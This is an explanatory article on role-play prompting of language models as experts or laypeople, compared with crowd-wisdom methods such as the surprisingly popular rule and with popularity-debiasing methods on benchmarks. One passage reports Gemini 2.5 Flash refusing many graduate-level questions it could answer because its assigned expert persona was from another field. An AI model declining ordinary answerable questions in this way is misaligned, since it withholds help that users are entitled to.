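# Role-play prompting of language models as experts or as the general public, and whether it recovers correct minority answers

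## How expert and public personas are meant to test a consensus

Role-play prompting means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. The instruction, or persona prompt, can be a single line such as "you are a physics expert". To test a consensus, a researcher asks the model a question under an expert persona, which names a specialist, and then again under a public persona, which asks for the answer an ordinary member of the population would give. The researcher hopes that matching answers indicate a consensus worth trusting, and that differing answers indicate a popular error and point to a correct answer that only a minority holds.

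The closest precedent for this comparison comes from research on human crowds, where the standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer yes, but the capital is Harrisburg.

### Why the majority gets Philadelphia wrong

Majority voting takes whichever answer the most respondents give. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, trace its mathematical defence to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter has a better than even chance of picking the right option, and the voters err independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. On the Philadelphia question, the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so a bigger group makes the wrong answer more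 likely to win.

This can happen even when everyone reasons well. Most respondents probably remember only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, and "yes" is a fair guess from that. The few who vote "no" probably also know that Harrisburg is the capital. Dražen Prelec, an economist and cognitive scientist at MIT, told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that crowd error of this kind is not random noise, because some evidence is widely known and some is known only to small groups.

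McCoy and Prelec give an example in which 80% of people receive a clue if answer A is true, and 70% receive it if answer B is true. The clue slightly favours A, so anyone who starts from even odds and receives it should vote for A. If B is true, 70% of people still receive the clue and vote for A, so A wins.

Asking people how sure they are and giving confident votes more weight does not fix the result on the Philadelphia question, because the people who say yes are about as confident as the people who say no.

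### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a different repair. Each respondent makes two reports: their own answer, and a prediction of what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The rule then selects the answer that does better than the crowd expected:

surprise(answer) = actual share of votes − average predicted share of votes

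With round numbers, chosen here for illustration, the Philadelphia question works out as follows. Eighty percent of respondents vote yes, and on average they predict that 95% of people will say yes. Twenty percent vote no, and they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 76% + 16% = 92%

The actual vote is 80% "yes", 12 points below the predicted 92%, and 20% "no", 12 points above the predicted 8%. The rule picks "no" because it received a larger share than predicted.

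The rule selects the right answer here because the minority expects to be a minority. If the no voters had believed that nearly everyone agreed with them, and had predicted only 10% for "yes", the average prediction would have been 78%. The actual "yes" vote of 80% would have exceeded that, and the rule would have selected the wrong answer. Prelec put the idea loosely in a Princeton press release, which PsyPost published as *In crowd wisdom, the ‘surprisingly popular’ answer can trump ignorance* (2017): "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

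For yes-or-no questions, Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always finds the answer best supported by the evidence if the crowd is ideal. An ideal crowd is infinitely large and not unanimous. Its members consider two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it is not, and they share the same starting odds. Each member receives a private piece of evidence, which is independent of everyone else's once the true world is fixed. Everyone knows how common each piece of evidence would be in either world. Members use Bayes' rule both to update their beliefs and to predict other people's votes, and they vote for the answer they find more likely after updating.

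An answer gets more votes in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. A respondent who is unsure which world is real predicts a share between the two, so the average prediction for the true answer is too low. In the paper's example, "yes" would get 60% of votes in the real world, where Philadelphia is not the capital, and 90% in a world where it is. Predictions fall between those figures, but the actual share is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than respondents predicted.

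A companion theorem shows that votes and confidence alone cannot guarantee the correct answer, however large the crowd. Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), and model both questions with identical votes and confidence levels. The average predictions in the last row follow from their figures.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
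|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Actual "yes" vote | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| "Yes" vote if the other answer were true | 20/21 | 1/6 |
| Average predicted "yes" vote | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |

Only the predictions distinguish the two cases. Questions with more than two options are harder because several answers can get more votes than predicted. The guarantee then needs a longer formula and the further assumption that people who vote for an answer assign it a higher probability than other voters do.

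### How the rule fared with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies with a total of 490 items. Three of the studies used the same fifty statements, each naming the largest city in an American state as its capital, so the set included many cases like Philadelphia, which is easily mistaken for the capital of Pennsylvania. The others covered trivia, photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and modern artworks that gallery professionals and MIT students sorted by price.

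Across all items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia, where respondents mostly predicted a nearly even split, which left the rule little information to use. On items where the researchers had also collected confidence ratings, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could have been due to chance.

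The artworks show that the mechanism also applies outside trivia. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. Each judge reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule in effect reduced the share of votes needed for a high valuation from half to about a quarter.

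Later work supports the view that the predictions are what correct the majority's errors. When McCoy and Prelec ran a statistical model based on the same theory without the predictions, its conclusions were nearly the same as those of majority voting, with a median correlation of 0.995. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) gave each person more weight the further their own probability estimate was from what they expected others to say. On 500 true-or-false science statements, this method scored about six points better than a simple average, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

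The rule has been less successful at forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked people to predict football games, basketball games and the 2018 US elections. On football, the rule was right 51.4% of the time across the whole sample, against 53.9% for majority voting. Among participants who had scored well on a knowledge test, it did slightly better than majority voting, with 60.2% against 59.0% on football and 82.7% against 79.6% on the elections. In a well-informed basketball sample, it was right 67.3% of the time, against 65.9%. These small margins are fairly consistent with the theory, because the rule can only recover knowledge that somebody in the crowd has, and nobody knows the result of a game beforehand.

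### From a crowd to a single model

The persona method uses a single language model in place of a crowd, so it relies on prompts to represent both sides. The expert persona stands in for the informed minority. Popular belief can be represented by either the public persona or a crowd prediction, in which the model estimates what share of people would give each answer.

In an invented example, a researcher has a model answer whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania 25 times as a geographer and 25 times as an ordinary member of the public. The geographer persona answers "no" 11 times and "yes" 14 times; the public persona answers "no" 2 times and "yes" 23 times. "Yes" has the majority under both personas, so comparing only the majority answers would show agreement. A method modelled on the surprisingly popular rule would instead compare each answer's share under the two personas.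 It would select "no", because that answer's share is 36 points higher under the geographer persona (44%) than under the public persona (8%).

Persona prompting only loosely resembles the original rule. Prelec and colleagues compare a group's votes with that same group's predictions, and their proof relies on every respondent holding separate evidence. Fifty samples from one model all come from the same training, so they may well share the same errors, and the guarantee does not carry over. The two methods also treat expertise differently. Sebastian Seung, one of the rule's inventors, said in a press release published by PsyPost that the rule "does not look at anyone's resume or academic degrees"; people reveal what they know through their answers and predictions. A persona prompt instead assigns expertise before the model answers.

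Without the theorem, the method can be justified only by how often it is right. There are four possible outcomes. The counts below are again invented. They cover 100 yes-or-no questions, and the popular answer is right on 80 of them.

| | Popular answer right | Popular answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personas agree | Sound consensus (72) | Shared error that goes unnoticed (10) |
| Personas differ | False alarm: the expert persona has left the right answer (8) | Popular error exposed (10) |

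Someone using the method can see whether the expert persona agrees with the popular answer (the row), but not whether the popular answer is right (the column). With these counts, agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, since 72 of the 82 agreed answers are right, or 88%, compared with 80% of all popular answers. Disagreement is much weaker evidence that the popular answer is wrong. Only 10 of the 18 disputed questions are popular errors, and siding with the expert persona every time raises the total from 80 right answers to 82. If the expert persona rejected a correct popular answer 12 times instead of 8, siding with it would do worse than keeping the popular answer. Because popular answers are usually right, even a modest rate of false alarms can cancel the gain.

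### Answering in character and predicting a crowd

The choice between a public persona and a crowd prediction matters. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 59 questions from a Pew survey of Americans' economic opinions. In one condition, the model answered interview questions as an individual participant many times, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The researchers tested both conditions on three pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a post-trained version, which developers have trained further into an assistant.

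Base models were better at answering in character, and post-trained models were generally better at estimating the percentages. Error was measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. In the largest pair of models, the post-trained model's error was 0.185 when it estimated the percentages and 0.427 when it played participants. Dividing the answers evenly among the four options gives an error of 0.271. The base model's error when playing participants was 0.274, no better than the even split, although it did beat the even split on a second measure that gives credit for near misses. The post-trained models' answers were too uniform, and raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more varied, did not fix this. Those models also made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans about twice as large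 as they really are.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation that draws on Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026). *The Persona Selection Model* describes a model as learning to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. On that account, a chat model asked to be a member of the public produces the Assistant imitating one.

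Almost anyone who tries the persona comparison would use a post-trained model, so these results favour the crowd prediction as the stand-in for popular belief. But the results come from opinion questions, which have no right answer. A model might predict US political opinions accurately and still misjudge how many Americans think Philadelphia is a state capital.

### Why a persona might change an answer at all

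Asking a model to answer as a geographer doesn't change the information it has stored, but it could still change the answer. The usual explanation starts with the training text, which many kinds of people wrote. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the passage's likely author, and that these properties then shape what it writes next. A persona prompt states such properties directly instead of leaving the model to infer them.

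Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesize in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that truthful authors share features that a model can detect, such as formal style or agreement on certain facts, and that the model therefore learns a "truthful" kind of author and an "untruthful" kind. The model would then repeat a fact or a popular myth depending on which kind it infers from the context.

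They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could predict whether an answer would be truthful before the model began to write it, though it scored only about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They then trained the model further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that had no facts in common with them. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Because the test questions called for different facts, the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

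The improvement on TruthfulQA may be shallow. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the correct reply, so a model could improve a good deal just by learning to disagree. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, the improvement was only from 54% to 59%, well inside the margin of error.

Their clearest evidence comes from small models they trained from scratch on equations by made-up authors. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one (addition and subtraction, say), and the authors differed in how often they used the true one. When some authors were reliable across all the operators, the model extended a reliable author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use. When each author was reliable on a different handful of operators, the model did not generalize this way, even though every true answer was somewhere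 in its training data. The researchers could also read both the true and the false result from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. At least in this toy setting, the model computed both answers and then gave the one that fit the author.

That is encouraging for the persona method, because it would mean that the right answer can be present in a model that gives the popular one. But the support is indirect, because these experiments changed the models through training and, in the arithmetic case, labelled each author with a dedicated symbol. A one-line instruction to be an expert is a much weaker intervention, and it may elicit experts' writing style without their knowledge.

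### What the method needs

For the comparison to recover a correct minority answer, four things have to hold together.

1. The model holds the right answer. This fails more often than one might expect. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, drew 16 responses from each of three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions. Where the majority of the 16 was wrong, the right answer appeared anywhere among them in only 43% of cases. A new prompt can produce answers that the first 16 samples lacked, but no prompt can supply a fact or method the model never learned. On yes-or-no questions the right answer will nearly always turn up somewhere, and its presence proves very little.

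2. The expert persona brings the right answer out more often than the model would give it otherwise. How much more depends on the rule. If the researcher takes the expert persona's majority answer, the right one has to become the most frequent; if the researcher compares shares, a rise from 8% to 44% will do.

3. The public persona, or the crowd prediction, reproduces the errors that people really make. A model that plays an ordinary person and still answers "Harrisburg" shows competence leakage, meaning that it displays knowledge the character would lack, and the gap between the personas closes just where it should be widest. Playing a fool is no better. If the public persona gets things wrong at random, or says things no ordinary person believes, a disagreement with it carries no news about popular error. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*,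 who applied the surprisingly popular rule to language models with 25 samples per question, name the matching requirement there: some respondents must know the truth and also anticipate the majority's mistake.

4. The gap between the personas follows truth and not style. An expert persona might lean towards technical wording, towards hedged options, or towards whichever answer sounds like a correction of a myth. Any of these habits would produce disagreement with the public persona, and on a list made up entirely of popular misconceptions they would all look like expertise. This is why a test needs Columbia as well as Philadelphia. An expert persona that answers "no" to both has learned to contradict, and its success on Philadelphia tells us nothing about what the model knows.

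## Correcting for an answer's popularity without personas

A persona prompt can only elicit a right answer that the model already holds. Researchers can look for such answers without a persona, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the right one may rank high without ranking first.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives an example like the Philadelphia one. A model may name Seattle as the capital of Washington state and still give a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia, the small open model Llama3-8B ranked the right answer first only 17.2% of the time, but in its top five 57.9% of the time. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared three models' outputs with their internal states. Scores computed from the internal states ranked right answers above wrong ones more accurately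 than any score based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

So there is often a correct answer to recover, but we can't identify it from a list of five candidates alone. If Seattle comes first only because it is famous, correcting for fame might be enough to move Olympia to the top.

### TruthfulQA and imitated misconceptions

Much of the work on this idea uses TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The questions are meant to catch what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. GPT-3 gave one when it warned that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Its wrong answer to 1241 × 123 was a different kind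 of error, caused by learning too little from its training.

On this account, a larger model should do worse because it reproduces its training text more faithfully. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in 2021, when the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17 percentage points less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The wording of the questions probably didn't cause the decline, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia.

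This pattern no longer holds. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update to the benchmark, reports that the most capable models now often score highest and that even base models seem to improve with size.

Another result from 2021 matters more for persona prompts. A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the largest GPT-3's share of true answers from 20% with a standard prompt to 58%, but mostly by making the model more evasive. The benchmark counts "no comment" as true, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

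### Goel's surprisingly likely score

The surprisingly popular rule compares an answer's votes with the votes that the crowd predicted. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison inside a single model:

score(answer) = P(answer given the question) ÷ P(answer given only "?")

The numerator is the probability the model assigns to the answer when given the question. The denominator is the probability it assigns to the same words after a question mark alone, which stands in for how common the answer is in general. A high score means that the question made the answer much more likely than it would otherwise be.

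Goel gives the example of asking which Dutch city has the headquarters of the government. The answer is The Hague, but Amsterdam is bigger and better known. Goel suggests isolating the effect of fame by replacing "the government" with a placeholder, as in "Which city in the Netherlands has the headquarters of Z?" The probabilities below are invented, and Delft is not in Goel's example.

| | Full question | Placeholder question | Score |
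|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 50% | 60% | 0.83 |
| The Hague | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Delft | 1% | 0.2% | 5.0 |

Picking the most probable answer gives Amsterdam. Dividing by the second column puts The Hague well ahead of Amsterdam, because mentioning the government made The Hague three times as likely and Amsterdam slightly less likely. But Delft has the highest score, even though the model gives it almost no probability of being correct. The score doesn't require a minimum probability, so a very rare answer can win when its probability rises only a tiny amount.

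Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA with seven base models (four sizes of GPT-2 and three of LLaMA-2). For each question, the method picked an answer from a supplied list instead of having the model write one. A pick counted as correct if it was any of the true answers. The lists averaged 7.6 candidates, about 3.5 of them true, so picking at random would succeed roughly 46% of the time.

| Model | Most probable answer | Most probable, adjusted for length | Goel's score |
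|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

For LLaMA-2 70B, accuracy rose from 37% to 58%, but 37% is worse than random guessing, and the middle column suggests that answer length explains part of the gain. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long answer looks improbable whatever its content. Adjusting for length alone brought the 70B model to 51%, two-thirds of the improvement. Goel's score removes some of the same penalty, since a long answer is also improbable after a bare question mark. But length can't explain all of the score's benefit, because adjusting for length did nothing for GPT-2 XL, while Goel's score still added 16 points.

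Goel also tried subtracting the two probabilities, which is closer to the surprisingly popular rule. This left the 70B model at 36%. The probability of a whole sentence after a bare question mark is likely so small that subtracting it changes almost nothing.

### What the score gained and lost

For LLaMA-2 7B, Goel counted how many questions changed from wrong to right and how many changed the other way.

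| | Goel's score right | Goel's score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer right | 161 | 120 |
| Most probable answer wrong | 313 | 223 |

The score corrected 313 wrong answers and made 120 right answers wrong. Goel cites the 161 questions that stayed right as evidence that the score doesn't simply reverse the model's choice.

Goel's score was right on 57% of the questions where the model's most probable answer was right (161 of 281) and on 58% of those where that answer was wrong (313 of 536). Using the score therefore raised overall accuracy from 34% to 58%. But if the same rates held on questions where the most probable answer is right 80% of the time, switching to Goel's score would lower accuracy to about 58%.

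The score improved the 7B model's accuracy in 28 of the 38 categories. Accuracy rose from 4% to 74% on questions that invite confusion between people, and from 33% to 73% on plain misconceptions. The score lowered accuracy in seven categories, and two kinds of question account for much of that loss.

The first kind is the logical falsehood category, with questions such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?" Accuracy there fell from 86% to 29%. The model assigns a low probability to the answer "no", but without the question it assigns an even lower probability to the sentence denying that all real numbers are real numbers. "No" therefore scores high for the same reason as Delft.

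In the other kind, the right answer is "I have no comment", which is common in the misinformation category, where accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. That answer fits any question equally well, so no particular question makes it much more likely, and it can't get a high score. Goel suggests requiring an answer to have a minimum probability to win, and using "no comment" when no answer reaches it. Someone would have to tune that minimum for each kind of task.

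### How the choice of questions favours the method

TruthfulQA is unusually favorable to methods that avoid popular answers, because it has many questions like the Philadelphia one, where the popular answer is wrong, and few like the Columbia one, where the popular answer is right. Lin and colleagues tested their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 that they expected people and models to get wrong, without testing these on the model. Humanity's Last Exam, a later set of expert-level questions, went through a similar filter.

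Goel reported results for the filtered and unfiltered questions separately. For LLaMA-2 70B, the score rose 26 points on the filtered questions and 13 on the unfiltered ones. For LLaMA-2 7B, the gains were 25 and 23, and one of the GPT-2 models gained more on the unfiltered questions (14 points against 9). The filter alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But the researchers wrote both groups of questions to produce errors, so neither group shows what happens when the popular answer is usually right.

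One of the comparison methods in Goel's paper shortlisted the most probable answers to a question, then chose the one least likely to follow a prompt containing only a question mark. Goel remarks that lengthening the shortlist seemed to improve results on TruthfulQA, even though with a very long shortlist the question has almost no effect on the choice. Goel rightly dismissed this as a way of answering questions, but it suggests that on this benchmark, answers that are unusual sentences in their own right are more likely to be true.

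Later audits of the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, which its creators released in 2025, found the same weakness using other methods. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, including its length, hedging and number of negations. Without access to the question, it picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. It relies mostly on negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel (a different Goel) and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer choices alone and reached 83% accuracy.

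Goel anticipated part of this objection, that a method could appear to work on such a benchmark "by simply flipping the answers", and tested the score on two other benchmarks. In COPA, the model chooses which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a premise. In StoryCloze, it chooses which of two endings fits a four-sentence story. LLaMA-2 70B stayed at 88% on COPA and rose from 77% to 85% on StoryCloze. Across all seven models and both benchmarks, the only drop was one point, for one GPT-2 model on COPA.

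This is a fair reply to the charge that the score merely favors unpopular answers. A method that always flipped the answer would have reduced 88% to 12%, and the projected drop from 80% to 58% clearly doesn't apply to these tasks. But neither benchmark tests facts or sets a famous answer against an obscure one. The score still needs to be tested on factual questions where the famous answer is usually correct.

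### PopMCQ and PopDebias

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that test by controlling popularity directly. Its benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 questions from four existing sets, mostly about named people, places and things. For each question, GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers, from famous to obscure. The researchers measured each option's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, then used fixed rules to build six four-option versions of each question. They tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on these versions.

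Four of the six settings are adversarial, meaning that popularity conflicts with the truth. The accuracies below are averages over all the models and question sets, before and after PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues propose.

| Setting | Wrong options | Adversarial? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three at random | No | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | Yes | 43.8% | 75.8% |
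| Gradient | Three of decreasing popularity, all above the right answer | Yes | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| Direct contest | The most popular, plus two of medium popularity | Yes | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Reverse | Three less popular than the right answer | No | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| None of the above | The most popular and the two least popular; "None of the above" is right | Yes | 14.5% | 25.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that models chose popular but wrong options 66% of the time in the popular trap, comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one of the four question sets. The average across all models and sets was 53.6%, where blind guessing would give 50%. The "before" column doesn't show much of a pull towards popular answers either. Models were right 43.8% of the time when the right answer was the least popular option, and 43.3% when it was the most popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very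 famous wrong answers are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide a real pull.

The effect is clearer in stronger models. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025) was right 67.3% of the time when the right answer was the most popular option and 58.7% when it was the least popular. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) fell from 64.6% to 55.4%.

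There is also direct evidence that models can answer a question correctly and then choose a wrong option. Abdallah and colleagues had five of the open models answer the MuSiQue questions without any options. In the 1,529 cases where a model answered correctly, they gave the same model the popular-trap version, and it chose the right option only 52% of the time. Some of these errors could come from the multiple-choice format itself, and it is hard to say how many are due to popularity without the same figure for the other settings.

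PopDebias works on the probabilities that a model gives to the four options. It first estimates how strongly popularity is misleading the model on this question, as a number b. A small statistical model makes the estimate from the options' popularity and the model's confidence, after training on a sample of questions with known answers (10% by default). PopDebias then multiplies each option's probability by a weight:

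weight = 1 − b × (option's popularity ÷ highest popularity among the options)

Abdallah and colleagues work through a case with b = 0.732, where C is the right answer.

| Option | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.107 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.102 |

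The model's first choice was A, but after the correction, C has the largest product and wins. A last step rescales the products to sum to one and moves them closer together, which lowers the model's confidence without changing the winner.

The biggest gains are in the popular trap setting, where average accuracy rose by 32 points. DeepSeek-V2-Lite improved the most, from 31.1% to 85.2% on MuSiQue. But the right answer in this setting is always the least popular option, so always picking the option with the fewest page views would score 100% without reading the questions. A method that uses page views to favor less popular options is therefore bound to do well.

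The two settings that are not adversarial are more informative. With random wrong options, PopDebias gained 7 points, though this setting still somewhat favors the method because the right answers in PopMCQ tend to be obscure. When the right answer was the most popular option, PopDebias gained 2.5 points, whereas a crude penalty on popularity would have lowered accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that a correction can avoid penalizing correct popular answers. The result may depend on the training sample, since an estimator trained mostly on obscure right answers will learn to penalize popular ones.

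Abdallah and colleagues also tried correcting for popularity with only an instruction in the prompt. They told four models to choose based on factual accuracy and warned them that popular options may be wrong. An expert persona is also only an instruction, and it doesn't mention popularity. In the popular trap on MuSiQue, Llama-3-8B improved from 45.5% to 48.3%, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.0% to 37.8%, and the other two gained less than two points. PopDebias gained 21 to 34 points on the same questions.

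## Expert, layperson and child personas on graduate-level questions

Warning a model about popular options barely changed how often it was right, and telling it that it is an expert mostly doesn't help either. Two groups have tested expert personas by giving models the same questions with and without a persona. The second group also tried personas with very little knowledge.

### An early test with 162 personas

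By 2023 many people began their prompts by giving the model a role, and commercial chatbots did so by default ("You are a helpful assistant"). In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested whether this made answers more accurate. They ran nine open models from four families on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of exam questions in subjects from law to physics. They used 162 personas, including 112 occupations and 50 relationships such as mother or boss, and worded each both as "You are a lawyer" and as "You are talking to a lawyer".

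No persona did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Personas from the question's own field scored higher than personas from other fields, but only by about 0.4 percentage points. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. This counts somewhat against the theory that playing an expert brings out expert knowledge, because a model that is only told about its audience isn't playing the expert.

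The list of personas included students, janitors and strangers, but the prompts described none of them as ignorant. It therefore offers little evidence about what happens when a model plays someone who doesn't know the subject.

### Twelve prompts on two hard benchmarks

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), who work with the Generative AI Labs at the Wharton business school, filled that gap in *Playing Pretend*. They tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. None of these models is current any more.

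The first benchmark was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level, four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. As *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains, the set keeps only questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong, even with unrestricted web access. If an expert persona can recover answers that experts know and most other people get wrong, it should do well here. But the set has no questions like the Columbia one, where the popular answer is right.

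The second benchmark was a sample of 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) raised the number of options from four to as many as ten and dropped MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models could answer. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra options, so a wrong answer may not be one that people commonly believe. Basil and colleagues chose the three fields partly because models score lower on them, which leaves more room for improvement. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 72.6% overall but 55% on engineering and 51% on law.

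Wang and colleagues also examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. A persona can't supply missing knowledge, but it could in principle help with some of the other mistakes.

There were twelve prompts: a baseline with no persona, eight expert personas and three low-knowledge ones.

| Persona | Wording |
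|---|---|
| Expert | "You are a world-class expert in" physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, math, economics or history, followed by a claim to deep knowledge of the whole field |
| Layperson | "You are a layperson with no special training in this subject." |
| Child | A young child who believes they understand the world "but sometimes mixes things up" |
| Toddler | A 4-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese" |

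Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt at a temperature of 1.0, giving 4,950 answers per prompt on GPQA Diamond and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The lab also used GPQA's standard system prompt, so even the baseline described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

The lab reports its results as risk differences, so 0.05 means that the score under the persona was five percentage points above the baseline. *Prompting Science Report 1* by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), the first in the same series, tested its differences with a paired bootstrap-permutation test. This test compares scores on the same questions under two prompts. It then swaps the prompt labels at random, 5,000 times in that report, and counts how often the swaps produce a difference as large as the observed one.

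### Results for each persona

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona did significantly better than the no-persona baseline in any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. For a physics question, for example, the lab compared a physics expert, a math expert (an adjacent field) and an economics expert (an unrelated one).

When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned an expert persona whose field didn't fit the question, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Those refusals alone would cap its accuracy at about 58%. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* points out that the model did have the knowledge to respond. Refusing arguably fits the role, since a real economist might well decline a question on quantum mechanics. But a refusal is neither agreement nor disagreement, so anyone comparing personas has to decide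 how to count it.

On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant improvement under any expert persona, and the lab counted nine significant drops. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, scoring modestly above its baseline with all five expert personas the lab lists for it, including 8.9 points above with the engineering expert (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). The questions covered only three fields, so at least two of the five personas were experts in a field that wasn't tested. This makes it less likely that the gain came from specialist knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain, and the lab suspects the effect is a quirk of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

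Other studies differ on how much expert personas matter. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often helped or made no difference and occasionally did harm, while *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found that they did about as much harm as good.

The low-knowledge personas had clearer effects. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini scored below its baseline as a layperson, young child and toddler, and GPT-4o scored significantly below its baseline as a toddler. On MMLU-Pro, the layperson and toddler personas lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models. The effects of the layperson persona, the closest of the three to a public persona, varied by model.

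In one exception, the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4), more than the engineering expert's 8.9 points. The lab calls this a quirk too, and with dozens of comparisons in the study it could also be luck. Playing a child is not a plausible way for the model to know more physics, but the same gain from an expert persona would have looked a lot like evidence of hidden knowledge.

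### Why a gap can appear without any expert knowledge

The results are lopsided: low-knowledge personas often lowered accuracy, and expert personas rarely raised it. This matters because the persona method looks at the gap between the two, and that gap has two parts:

expert − lay = (expert − baseline) + (baseline − lay)

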